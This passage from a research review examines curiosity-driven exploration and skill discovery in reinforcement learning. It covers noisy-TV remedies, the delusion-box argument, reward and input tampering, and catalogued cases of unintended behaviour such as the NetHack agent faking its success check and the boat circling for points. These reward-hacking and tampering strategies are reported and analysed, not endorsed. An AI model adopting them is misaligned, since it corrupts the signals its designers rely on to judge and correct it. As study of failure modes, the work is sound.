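where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the current observation and action, $e_{\text{new}}$ is the current model's squared error and $g$ estimates the logarithm of the old one. Because $g$ learns an average over many frames, one lucky or unlucky frame has less effect on the comparison. Hou and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. Their proof assumes bell-shaped noise that is independent from frame to frame.

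Several of their tests come close to an agent spoiling its own camera. In a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 positions, an agent that chose to stand still saw a random photograph instead of the maze. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring still visited 1,340 positions on average, more than agents using any other method tested. In another test, the agent drove a simulated car in a valley and had an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited.

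| Method | Bins visited without the extra control | Bins visited with it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The fall from 90.9% to 12.8% in the last row may overstate how attractive the noise was, because an agent that set the control at random would also freeze the car some of the time and so explore less. Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over the ensemble is also uncertain, because its results varied widely across the five runs. Without noise, it did clearly worse than the ensemble.

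Because the reward uses the logarithm of the error, every tenfold drop in error adds about 2.3 to the reward, however small the error already is. An agent with a dead camera might therefore keep getting rewarded as its model predicts the black image more and more exactly. The closest evidence is a test with a handwritten digit that never changed. The reward in that test reached zero after about 150 training steps, so any such bonus would probably be short-lived.

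Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, instead subtract the part of the error that no training can remove. A small network called the critic estimates how large the error will still be once the world model has finished learning, and the reward is

$$r = e_{\text{now}} - \text{critic's estimate}$$

The critic's task is easier than the world model's because the critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict. In the test, its estimate for random input came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps.

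The test world was a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the world model's error on the left half, where an untrained model has an error of about 7.

| Reward | Share of last 5,000 steps in the learnable half | Final error there |
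|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| Learning progress, same frame | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 95.3% | 1.74 |

RND did badly when it received the pixels. In the linear case, its reward for 200-pixel noise would have vanished after 200 frames, yet the agent was still among the random cells at the end. A small remaining error is probably enough to keep it there when the familiar cells give even less reward. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) also found RND resilient in principle but badly affected in a maze where noise often blocked the agent's view. Giving RND the agent's position solved the problem in the grid, but a robot that locates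 itself by camera would lose that protection if its camera input were spoiled.

Same-frame learning progress did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this mainly to a single frame being an unreliable basis for judging progress. The built-in $2\alpha$ reward for noise may also have contributed. Random movement was unusually effective here because the agent started on the border and had no walls in its way. The result for the agent rewarded for entering rarely visited cells is harder to explain, because it spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent did but learned much less.

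The noise in this grid was also easy to recognise. When each pixel is 0 or 1 with even odds and the model predicts 0.5, every frame gives the same error. Noise from a real camera produces errors that vary from frame to frame. Because the experiment set all negative rewards to zero, only frames with above-average errors would earn a reward. For bell-curve noise on 200 pixels, with the squared error averaged over the pixels, this would leave a permanent reward of about 0.04. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method outside the grid.

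In the maze and the grid, the agent could move away from the noise or stop triggering it, but a robot with a permanently broken camera can do neither. The newer remedies would then give the robot very little reward, which helps if it can foresee that loss before it breaks the camera.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal agent would do if it could choose its own input. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent can give the box a program that changes the incoming observation in any way. They considered four types of agent, which differ only in what they maximise.

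A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it believes with probability $P$ that the box exists, and expects an average reward of $\bar{r}$ without using it. Using the box is then worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

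$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 on average has to be at least two-thirds sure. One that already earns 0.9 has to be about 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a description of the goal, so it would use the box to give itself matching observations. A prediction-seeking agent earns a point for every correct prediction, so it would make the box produce a simple repeating sequence and would stop observing the world. SMiRL gives a robot much the same incentive because it rewards the robot when its lens is covered.

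The remaining type, the knowledge-seeking agent, tries to rule out as many false theories of its environment as it can. It would not use the box consistently, because the box can only return what the agent programmed it to return, so the agent learns nothing about the world from it. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but cannot fake knowledge, since it already knows whatever it puts there.

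The 2011 agent would not write itself a false picture, but it might still be drawn to a broken camera that produced noise on its own. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the agent works only in a world without randomness. In a world with randomness, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television for ever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) describes a later version that does not treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never escape.

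The faulty camera shows why measuring information solves the problem. If the robot knows the noise has a variance of 1 but starts with no idea of its average, then after $n$ frames it gains $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 1/n)$ of information about that average from the next one. After 100 frames this is about 0.005, roughly half the reward from ensemble disagreement. Disagreement also stops rewarding noise over time because it approximates the information the robot can still gain.

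In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analysed a permanent choice between noise and information. An agent faces an imaginary machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off for good. Or it can skip the inspection and keep the display, which shows partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that generates them, so it learns nothing from the display. They proved that every agent that maximises its discounted surprise skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor. An agent that maximises empowerment, its ability to influence what it will observe, also skips it, because the agent can affect the digits by pressing buttons.

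Rewards for changes in belief can also be flawed, since they may favour receiving less evidence in stages over receiving all of it at once. But when there are finitely many possible worlds, an undiscounted reward for total information gained always ranks a more informative policy higher.

### Tampering with the input to a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) says an agent can corrupt its reward by changing either the program that computes the reward or the information that program receives. Damaging a sensor to gain reward is the second kind, called input tampering. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

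Their definition of tampering depends on what the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what the camera shows, but within the range the designers expected. It tampers when it changes the relation between the world and the observation beyond that range. In their example, an agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. Certain squares let it add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

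One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that it can depend on whether the agent visited the squares with the fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues showed that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a history-based reward can avoid the problem by rewarding the agent only while it acts that way. They concede that this is impractical, because anyone who could write such a reward could usually program the behaviour directly. A useful version would have to reward success however the agent achieved it.

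The other remedy, from Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Hibbard used his own dogs as an example. He could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged their happiness from that belief. Watching a film would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs. Similarly, a robot that has taped a diamond to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty. Hibbard gave two examples to support the idea but no general proof. The designer also has to describe in advance which features of the agent's model should determine the reward, before the agent has learned that model.

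Everitt and colleagues identified three further conditions. The reward program must read the agent's beliefs correctly, the observations must at least sometimes show how the task is going, and the agent must have no reason to corrupt its own world model. They meet the last condition with an agent that judges future outcomes by its present model, so it gains nothing by changing the model later.

Neither remedy transfers easily to curiosity, and Everitt and colleagues left intrinsic rewards to future work. A curious robot has no set goal, such as collecting diamonds, so designers would have to specify which surprises are legitimate. They could use a world model that tracks the camera's condition separately from the room, and reward the robot only for what it learns about the room. Rewarding learning progress also conflicts with the last condition, because it rewards the agent for changing its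 world model.

### From ideal agents to robots

Tampering is easier for the agents in the delusion-box argument than for robots. Ring and Orseau assume unlimited computing power and an agent that has explored enough to be confident the box exists. In the main version of the argument, the agent loses nothing by using the box and cannot be harmed by it. Viteri and colleagues likewise prove what the best policies would do, without claiming that training would find them. In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, tampering becomes a goal only if the agent can do it and gains reward from it. Their diagrams can rule out such a goal but cannot confirm it. They wrote in 2021 that most reinforcement-learning agents at the time were not capable of serious tampering.

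But an agent doesn't need much foresight if tampering is easy. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the agent could replace its true observation with noise by taking one action. This did no damage, and the noise stopped as soon as the agent chose a different action. An agent can learn such a trick by trial and error, just as it could learn to cover a lens. Permanent damage is much harder to learn that way, so it would usually take foresight.

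Robots with world models have some of this foresight. The method in *CIG*, for example, trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. But if a robot has never struck its camera, its world model has no data on what would follow, so the imagined result may be wrong. When the reward is based on ensemble disagreement, this lack of data can encourage the robot to strike the camera, because the models may disagree strongly about what happens next, which makes the imagined reward high. The reward would fall quickly once the robot had seen some noisy frames, but the camera would already be broken.

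## What have these agents learned that nobody asked for?

Researchers have recorded many behaviours that nobody requested, although a robot that strikes its own camera out of curiosity is still hypothetical. Most of these behaviours appeared in simulation, and they range from useful skills to movements that could break a real robot. Far fewer have been recorded on physical robots, and the clearest case of physical strain there involved a robot trained with a task reward.

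### Lifting cubes and leaping backwards

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained two simulated robots at DeepMind on curiosity alone, using a world model's prediction error as the reward. One was a six-jointed arm with a three-fingered gripper and cubes to handle. The other was OP3, a small humanoid with 20 joints.

Over about 100,000 practice episodes, the arm pushed objects up the slanted walls of its workspace, lifted the cubes, carried them further, balanced them on their edges and picked up two at once. The humanoid learned to walk upright, balance on one foot, sit down without falling and catch itself after leaping backwards. The researchers had hoped for varied behaviour, but they had not written a reward for any of these movements or chosen which ones would appear.

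The behaviours did not last. As the arm kept lifting the red cube, the reward for lifting it fell. Training then pushed the policy towards something less familiar, such as moving the cube out of the workspace or handling the other one, and the new behaviour overwrote the old. How such a robot behaves in use therefore depends on when its designers stop training. A policy that lifts cubes might, after a little more training, move them out of the workspace instead.

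Groth and colleagues also tested whether the discarded behaviours were worth keeping. They saved copies of the arm's policy during training, picked five at random and made them available to an arm learning to lift the red cube for a task reward. Copies from the middle of training helped most. With them, the arm learned about as quickly as one given a series of hand-designed rewards for reaching, moving and lifting the cube.

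### Rolling instead of running

Skill discovery rewards an agent for behaviours that differ from one another, and the results depend on how a method measures the difference. One well-known method is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". A second network guesses the robot's randomly drawn skill $z$ from its situation $s$. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) gives the reward as

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

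where $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing that skill and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the second network assigns to it. With 100 equally likely skills, the reward is zero if the network guesses at random and 4.61 if it is certain. At 90% certainty, the reward is already 4.50. A robot that simply holds 100 slightly different poses can therefore earn nearly the full reward, and it gains almost nothing by learning to walk.

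Agents do tend to settle for this. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that combine the same kind of reward with guidance from example videos. In simulated running tests, agents trained with either method learned to stand upright near the starting point and hardly moved.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, designed a method that pushes the robot to travel. A network $\phi$ assigns each situation a point on a kind of map, and each skill $z$ is a direction on that map. The reward for moving from situation $s$ to the next one, $s'$, is

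$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

which is the distance the robot has moved in the chosen direction. Training keeps consecutive situations no more than about one unit apart. Two points can then be far apart only if the robot needs many steps to get from one to the other. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the points in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t))^{\top} z = (\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$$

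Apart from discounting, the total reward depends only on where the robot starts and ends, so one that rolls across the floor can earn as much as one that runs.

Simulated animals trained with METRA learned to roll. Kim and colleagues found that a four-legged robot moved mainly by rolling. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a simulated cheetah three times each. The version that received direct measurements of its body rolled over roughly half the time, while the version that saw only images flipped in more than 70% of episodes. Rolling is probably easier to discover than running, which needs many joints to work together.

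Both groups warned that rolling and flipping could damage a real robot, but this is a prediction, since they worked only in simulation. They were also presenting ways to steer skill discovery away from such movements, so they had good reason to pick tests in which rolling was common.

Park and colleagues wanted varied ways of getting around, and METRA was the first method of its kind to find them for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that learned from images. But success is usually measured by state coverage, which counts how many places the skills reach and does not show whether the robot ran or rolled. In the image-based cheetah test by Yang and colleagues, METRA flipped more often than their own method, which seldom did, but the two covered about as much ground.

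The same reward also sends robots where they should not go. Both groups marked part of the simulated floor as hazardous. METRA had no information about the hazard, so it explored that part as readily as the rest. Nothing in this training would teach a household robot to avoid stairs.

### A humanoid that lay down

METRA learned much less on a more complicated body. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a simulated human figure with 23 powered body parts. The agent received 358 numbers describing the figure's pose and movement. In every run and with every setting tested, the figure fell to the floor and lay still, in a different position for each skill.

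Training had gone well by METRA's own measure, which counts lying in different positions as behaving differently. But the skills were little use for other tasks. The figure scored about 6 on average across 45 movement tasks, compared with about 250 for agents trained separately on each task, and it reached none of the 50 target poses.

This seems to contradict the earlier success with a humanoid. Tirinzoni and colleagues think the earlier setup encouraged the humanoid to travel. It saw a floor whose colour varied from place to place, and its map had only two dimensions, so crossing the floor was probably the easiest way to make situations differ. To test this, they retrained METRA with a map that took in only the velocity of the pelvis, and the figure moved in various directions. They had still not told it to walk anywhere, but the new map narrowed what counted as a different situation.

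The researchers suspect that every existing skill-discovery method would fail on this body without such help, but they tested only METRA on its own. Their own system, which learned partly from about 29 hours of recorded human motion, scored about 152 on the same tasks. DeepMind's OP3 learned to walk without recordings, but its body was simpler and it was rewarded for prediction error, so the two results are hard to compare.

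A humanoid that lies still is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it has to fall over first, and a full-sized robot could damage itself or hit someone nearby as it fell.

### A real robot at a real door

Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*, used curiosity to train a robot with four wheeled legs. It balances on its hind wheels and uses its front legs as arms. The robot is physical, but all its learning took place in simulation. It did have a task, earning one point for each step that a door stood open at roughly 86 to 120 degrees. Further rewards encouraged it to stay upright and move smoothly. The curiosity reward came from random network distillation, which rewards the robot for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen.

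Without curiosity, the robot stood still and never learned the task. With curiosity, it first learned to stand, then began to play with the door handle, later pushed the door slightly open, and eventually discovered the task reward. In the package version of the task, it slid a parcel around the table, learned to grip it between its front wheels, wiggled it and moved it towards a bin. The table shows how many of ten training runs succeeded.

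| Training method | Push door | Pull door | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward without curiosity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity about everything the robot observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity about the door or package only, lowest weight | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Hand-designed rewards for each stage | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Playing with the handle was close to what the researchers intended, because they had restricted the robot's curiosity to the door's hinge, its handle and the distance to the handle. They had less control over how the robot did the job. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting values for training, significantly changed the learned behaviour. Robots from different runs held the door open in quite different poses. Schwarke and colleagues call this sensitivity to the seed a key finding.

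Some side effects were unwanted. When the simulation included the camera's limited field of view, the robot leaned over the bin to keep the package in sight and fell, so the researchers left that limit out of the package task. To keep the robot from learning to throw the package, they also ended any attempt in which the package lost contact with both the table and the front wheels before it was near the bin.

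The physical robot then opened a push door more than 15 times in a row and delivered a package more than five times in a row. It once lost its grip on the package but quickly picked it up again. The curiosity reward had not disappeared completely by the end of training, but the researchers saw no unwanted behaviour as a result.

This is good evidence that curiosity can help train a dependable robot, at least for short tasks in a laboratory. But the curiosity was narrow, other rewards discouraged rough movement, and the physical robot ran a frozen policy. A robot that kept learning from curiosity around people would be a much harder test.

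### Flowers, hips and a hallucinated oracle

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Only a few involve rewards for novelty or exploration.

The clearest example comes from the video game *Pokémon Red*. A programmer named Whidden rewarded an agent whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. The reward was meant to make the agent explore, and it quickly left the starting room. Then it stopped in a part of the first town with rippling water, moving flowers and people walking about. Their combined movements kept producing new screens, so staying there was an easier way to earn rewards than travelling to the next town. Whidden had not foreseen this but fixed it by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new. This is the noisy-TV problem,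 caused here by the game's ordinary animation, and it resembles the behaviour of the agent in *Alien* that kept crossing the screen to trigger a sound.

In another case, researchers used a method that rewards new behaviour to find as many walking styles as possible for a simulated humanoid. They sorted the styles by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no style could score zero for both feet. The simulation normally restarted whenever the humanoid's body dropped too low, but the researchers removed this rule to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the floor. This counted as a new walking style under the researchers' measure, but it would strain the hips of a real humanoid.

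In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent was rewarded for finding a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and for exploring. Researchers had derived the exploration reward from a language model's judgement of what progress in NetHack looks like. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than they expected. They then found that it was staying on the first level, where it hunted and ate a creature called a yellow mold. Eating the mold made the agent's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle.

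The agent exploited an error in the task reward, which relied on appearance to check success. But Dharna and colleagues report that earlier methods had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the better exploration reward had led the agent to it. Of the cases in the collection, this is the closest to the 2020 warning about damaged sensors. The agent corrupted what its character saw, and therefore the information used to calculate the reward, which fits Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering. However, the exploration reward did not reward the corruption itself, as a reward for mismatches between sight and sound would.

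### Surprises from task rewards

Many of the other cases come from task rewards. The table gives examples, from games and simulations, of behaviours the designers had not intended.

| Agent | What earned reward | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Boat in a racing game | Points in the game | To circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets for ever, often while on fire, without finishing the race |
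| Team in StarCraft II | Damage to enemies, including their shields | To let the shields recharge so that it could damage them again |
| Team in StarCraft II, in an earlier experiment | Success in battle | To leave the area in which it had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought instead |
| Hiders in hide-and-seek | Staying out of sight | To pick up a wall and run away behind it across an endless field |
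| Player trained inside a world model of Doom | A high score in the modelled game | To move in ways that stopped the modelled monsters from firing, which would not work in the real game |

People can misjudge behaviour too. In one experiment, people watched video clips of a robotic claw and chose the clip in which it looked closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object.

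Task rewards can also produce odd movement when nothing has technically gone wrong. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare clips of their humanoid with clips of agents trained on one task at a time. On tasks defined by a reward, people judged the task-trained agent more natural in only 4% of cases. When the reward for running required only high speed, the task-trained agent moved completely unnaturally.

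Two cases in the collection by Dharna and colleagues involved physical equipment. The more serious was in a tokamak, a fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to hold hot plasma in place. DeepMind researchers trained a controller to keep the plasma stable, which it did partly by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. Using them this way put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists who ran the tokamak were surprised that this worked at all, but they asked the researchers not to do it again because they feared the machine would eventually break. The researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it worked without the strain.

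The controller earned reward for stable plasma and lost nothing for wear on the machine. The engineers knew not to use those coils that way but had not thought to include that in the reward. The same gap would let a curious robot damage its microphone, though curiosity played no part here.

The other case was harmless. Researchers used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to build a circuit that produced a steady signal. One circuit earned a near-perfect score by working as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. A simulation of the circuit alone would probably not have included those signals, so nobody could have found this trick that way.

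### How often does it happen?

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often such behaviour occurs. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts because they were surprising, and did not try to list every known example. Researchers are more likely to remember and write about an agent that ate a hallucinogenic mold than a curious robot that did nothing unusual. Some failures probably also go unreported, since a company has little reason to publicise a robot that wrecked itself during training.

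The existing percentages apply to particular set-ups. METRA's cheetah flipped in more than 70% of episodes, but that figure comes from one method and one simulated body, trained three times. Researchers cannot use it to estimate how likely a curious household robot would be to learn to throw itself on the floor. For that, they would have to train many robots under realistic conditions and publish every run, including those where nothing unusual happened.

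## Why is it hard to say in advance what will be learned?

Predicting a curious robot's behaviour before training would be cheaper and safer than training many robots to see what they do, but it is hard because the reward changes as the robot learns and many different behaviours earn the same reward. Designers also don't know everything the robot's body and surroundings allow it to do, and chance events early in training can change the result.

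### A reward that moves

The reward for novelty shrinks as a robot repeats an experience, whereas the dishwasher robot always gets one point for putting a plate in the rack. One simple novelty reward is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th visit to a situation, so the robot gets 1 point the first time it nudges a glass and 0.1 the hundredth time. A designer therefore has to know what a novelty-seeking robot has already done to predict what it will do next.

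Chance events early in learning don't always make behaviour harder to predict. Suppose a robot can drum on a pan or ring a bell, and by chance it starts with the pan. The reward for drumming falls, so the robot switches to the bell, and in the long run it practises both about equally, whichever it tried first. Chance has lasting effects when one behaviour makes another possible. For example, a robot that happens to learn gripping first can go on to lifting and stacking, but if it learns pushing first, it may push everything off the table and have nothing left to grip.

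In skill discovery, the reward for one skill also depends on what the other skills do. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, reward a skill for going where the others don't. With eight equally likely skills, the simplest form of their reward is

$$r = \log \frac{d_z(s)}{\bar{d}(s)}$$

where $d_z(s)$ is how often skill $z$ visits situation $s$, and $\bar{d}(s)$ is the average over all eight skills. If only one skill ever goes to a certain corner of the room, it earns $\log 8$, or 2.08, there. If a second skill goes there equally often, each earns 1.39, and if all eight do, they earn nothing. The first skill to settle in the corner therefore makes it less attractive to the rest.

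Xiao and colleagues add another reward for reaching situations that are new to the skill itself, and this reward shrinks each time the skill returns to them. During training, the eight skills move apart, spread out until they overlap, and move apart again, and where each one ends up depends on where the others have gone.

### Many behaviours with the same score

Many skill-discovery methods try to maximise the mutual information between skills and situations:

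$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

Here $Z$ is the skill and $S$ is the situation the robot is in. $H(Z)$ is an observer's uncertainty about which skill is running before they look at the robot, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains after they look. With eight equally likely skills, $H(Z)$ is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The remaining uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so no set of eight skills can score more than 2.08.

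Very small differences between skills are enough to reach that score. Suppose each of eight skills holds the robot's elbow at a different angle, one degree apart, and the joint sensor has a typical error of a tenth of a degree. An observer would then confuse two skills less than once in a million readings, so the score is 2.08. Eight ways of rolling across the floor could not score higher. Spacing the elbow angles ten degrees apart would not raise the score either, because, as Park and colleagues point out, mutual information does not depend on scale.

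If the robot can hold 1,000 distinguishable poses, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose eight of them, and all of these choices tie for the top score. A designer therefore cannot tell from the formula which set of skills training will settle on.

Standing still can even score slightly higher than moving. Suppose an attempt lasts 200 steps. Eight poses with different elbow angles might be indistinguishable for the first 2 steps, while eight rolling robots might stay close together for the first 20. Averaged over the attempt, the poses would score 2.06 and the rolls 1.87.

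*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) identified this weakness and proposed rewarding skills for the distance they travel. DIAYN, the method described in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), already guarded against it partly by encouraging each skill to act as randomly as possible. Random movement would blur elbow angles that are only one degree apart, so the skills have to differ more for an observer to tell them apart. But DIAYN still doesn't specifically reward the robot for moving to a different place.

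### How METRA narrows the choice

Mutual information compares how skills and situations actually occur together with how they would occur together if the choice of skill made no difference. The comparison registers whether the skills lead to different situations but not how different those situations are. Park and colleagues kept the comparison in METRA but changed the measure:

$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \mathcal{W}\bigl(p(s,z),\; p(s)\,p(z)\bigr)$$

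$\mathcal{W}$ is the Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions were heaps of sand, it would be the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting both the amount of sand and how far it moves. Skills that lead to situations far from each other therefore score higher than skills that lead to similar ones.

METRA defines the distance between two situations as the smallest number of steps the robot needs to get from one to the other. On its learned map, each step moves the robot at most about one unit. The table compares the two scores for a 200-step attempt, ignoring the opening steps, when the skills look alike.

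| What the eight skills do | Mutual information | METRA's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| All hold the same pose | 0 | 0 |
| Hold eight poses, each 5 steps from the start | 2.08 | at most 5 |
| Roll in eight directions | 2.08 | at most 200 |

Holding a pose no longer earns the same reward as rolling, but rolling can still earn as much as running. If running is twice as fast, a map that covered both would give running up to twice the reward of rolling. But the program builds its map only from what the robot has done. Until the robot happens to try a faster stride, one step of rolling can count as a full unit and earn the maximum reward.

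METRA's distance measure also makes some behaviour easier to predict. The map usually has only a few dimensions, and training tends to use them for the changes that take the most steps. Park and colleagues proved that a simplified version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Suppose a robot needs 100 steps to walk the length of a room, 60 to cross its width and 5 to raise an arm. A map with two dimensions would represent the robot's position on the floor but not its arm, so a designer could expect the robot to learn ways of moving around the room.

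The experiments partly support this. Park and colleagues trained METRA eight times on each of four simulated bodies, and every run produced varied ways of getting around. When they gave it a fixed list of skills instead of directions on the map, it also learned a backflip and a motionless pose. A designer could have predicted that the bodies would learn to travel, but probably not the backflip. The same reasoning would have been wrong about the humanoid that lay down and stayed there.

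Researchers also disagree about why METRA works. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA still roughly maximises mutual information, with an added bonus for exploration. A simpler method they built on that basis performed about as well as METRA on six simulated control tasks. If METRA works because of the bonus, its distance measure is a less reliable guide to what it would do on a new robot body.

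METRA's formulas also suggest that it would give a robot little reason to damage its sensors, although this is a calculation, not an experimental result. A robot can break its microphone in a few steps but cannot repair it. Park and colleagues note that their map measures the distance between two states by the shorter of the journeys there and back, so "intact" and "broken" are only a few units apart. The broken microphone's crackling would add little incentive, because any burst of noise can follow any other in a single step.

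Zheng and colleagues point out, however, that the program limits only the average squared length of a step, so a rare event can count as a long step. Over 100 steps, the robot could use its whole allowance on a single jump of 10 units, since $10^2 = 100$. If it instead moved one unit per step, it would use the same allowance but cover 100 units, so it would still earn ten times as much.

### What the geometry predicts

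*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out which behaviours maximise mutual information when training is perfect. It describes each policy by the share of time the robot spends in each situation. In a home with three rooms, the shares are three numbers that add up to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle. If we ignore travelling time, each corner is a policy that keeps the robot in one room all the time. With more situations, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides and many corners.

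If a reward depends only on the situation, at least one of the policies that earn the most reward lies at a corner. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the skills that maximise mutual information also lie at corners. This is because mutual information equals the skills' average distance, measured in a particular way, from their own average, and the points furthest from that average are corners. Every such skill is therefore the best possible behaviour for some reward.

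Designers can predict from the theorem that the robot will learn extreme behaviour. It may learn to stay in the kitchen, but it will not learn to divide its day evenly between the kitchen and the hall. The skills it learns may still not be useful, because a skill may be best for a reward that nobody wants, such as a reward for lying on the left side.

Eysenbach and colleagues also showed that, apart from special symmetrical cases, a robot cannot learn more different skills than there are situations. There can be far more corners, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of situations. With 10 situations and 4 actions, there can be about a million corners, but the robot will learn at most 10 of them. In one example with three situations, it learned only two skills, and any further skills would be duplicates.

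They also found that the skills' average behaviour is the best starting point for learning an unknown task, if one prepares for the worst case and assumes an idealised form of later training. Skills that are hard to predict can therefore still be good preparation for later tasks.

A designer who knew every corner could, in principle, calculate which ones the robot would learn. But the proof assumes that the program can use any number of skills and that each skill has its own parameters. If the program has only eight skills, as in the elbow example, many sets of skills tie for the top score, and some include skills that are not at corners. In practice, skills also usually share one neural network, which may be unable to represent some corners.

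### What designers do not know

A real robot can face too many situations for anyone to list. DeepMind's small humanoid has 20 joints. If each joint had only 10 positions, the robot would have $10^{20}$ conceivable poses, and trying 50 a second would take about 63 billion years. Counting different speeds, objects and people would add many more situations.

Rewarding a robot for covering every situation does little to narrow down what it will learn. The robot can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without crossing the room. Park and colleagues found that several such methods failed to explore the surroundings of a simulated four-legged "ant", whose state consists of 29 numbers, and mostly produced chaotic movement.

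More generally, Tirinzoni and colleagues note that unsupervised training is meant to produce many varied policies but gives little guidance about which to prefer, and that it sometimes produces only a few. Recordings of human movement provide some of this guidance because they show which of the many possible movements people actually use.

Designers can also guide the learning by hand if they know what matters. Rho and colleagues wanted a four-legged robot to discover crawling, so they made body height one of the quantities in which its skills should differ. They list the need to choose such quantities by hand as a limitation of their method. They also found that too much sensor noise made training unstable, because it hid the differences between familiar and new situations. A forecast based on a clean simulation may therefore be wrong for a robot with noisy sensors.

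In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) expected many near-term risks to arise when systems move from simulation to the real world. Real surroundings offer possibilities missing from the simulator. For example, an evolved circuit learned to pick up signals from nearby computers.

### How much depends on chance?

The random seed sets the robot's starting values and the random choices made during training. A small difference in an early choice gives the robot different experience to learn from. Schwarke and colleagues trained ten curious robots that differed only in their seed, and three learned to pull a door open. METRA's eight runs on each body look more consistent, because all of them produced varied movement, but the comparison is loose because two robots can both learn to move around and still do it in very different ways.

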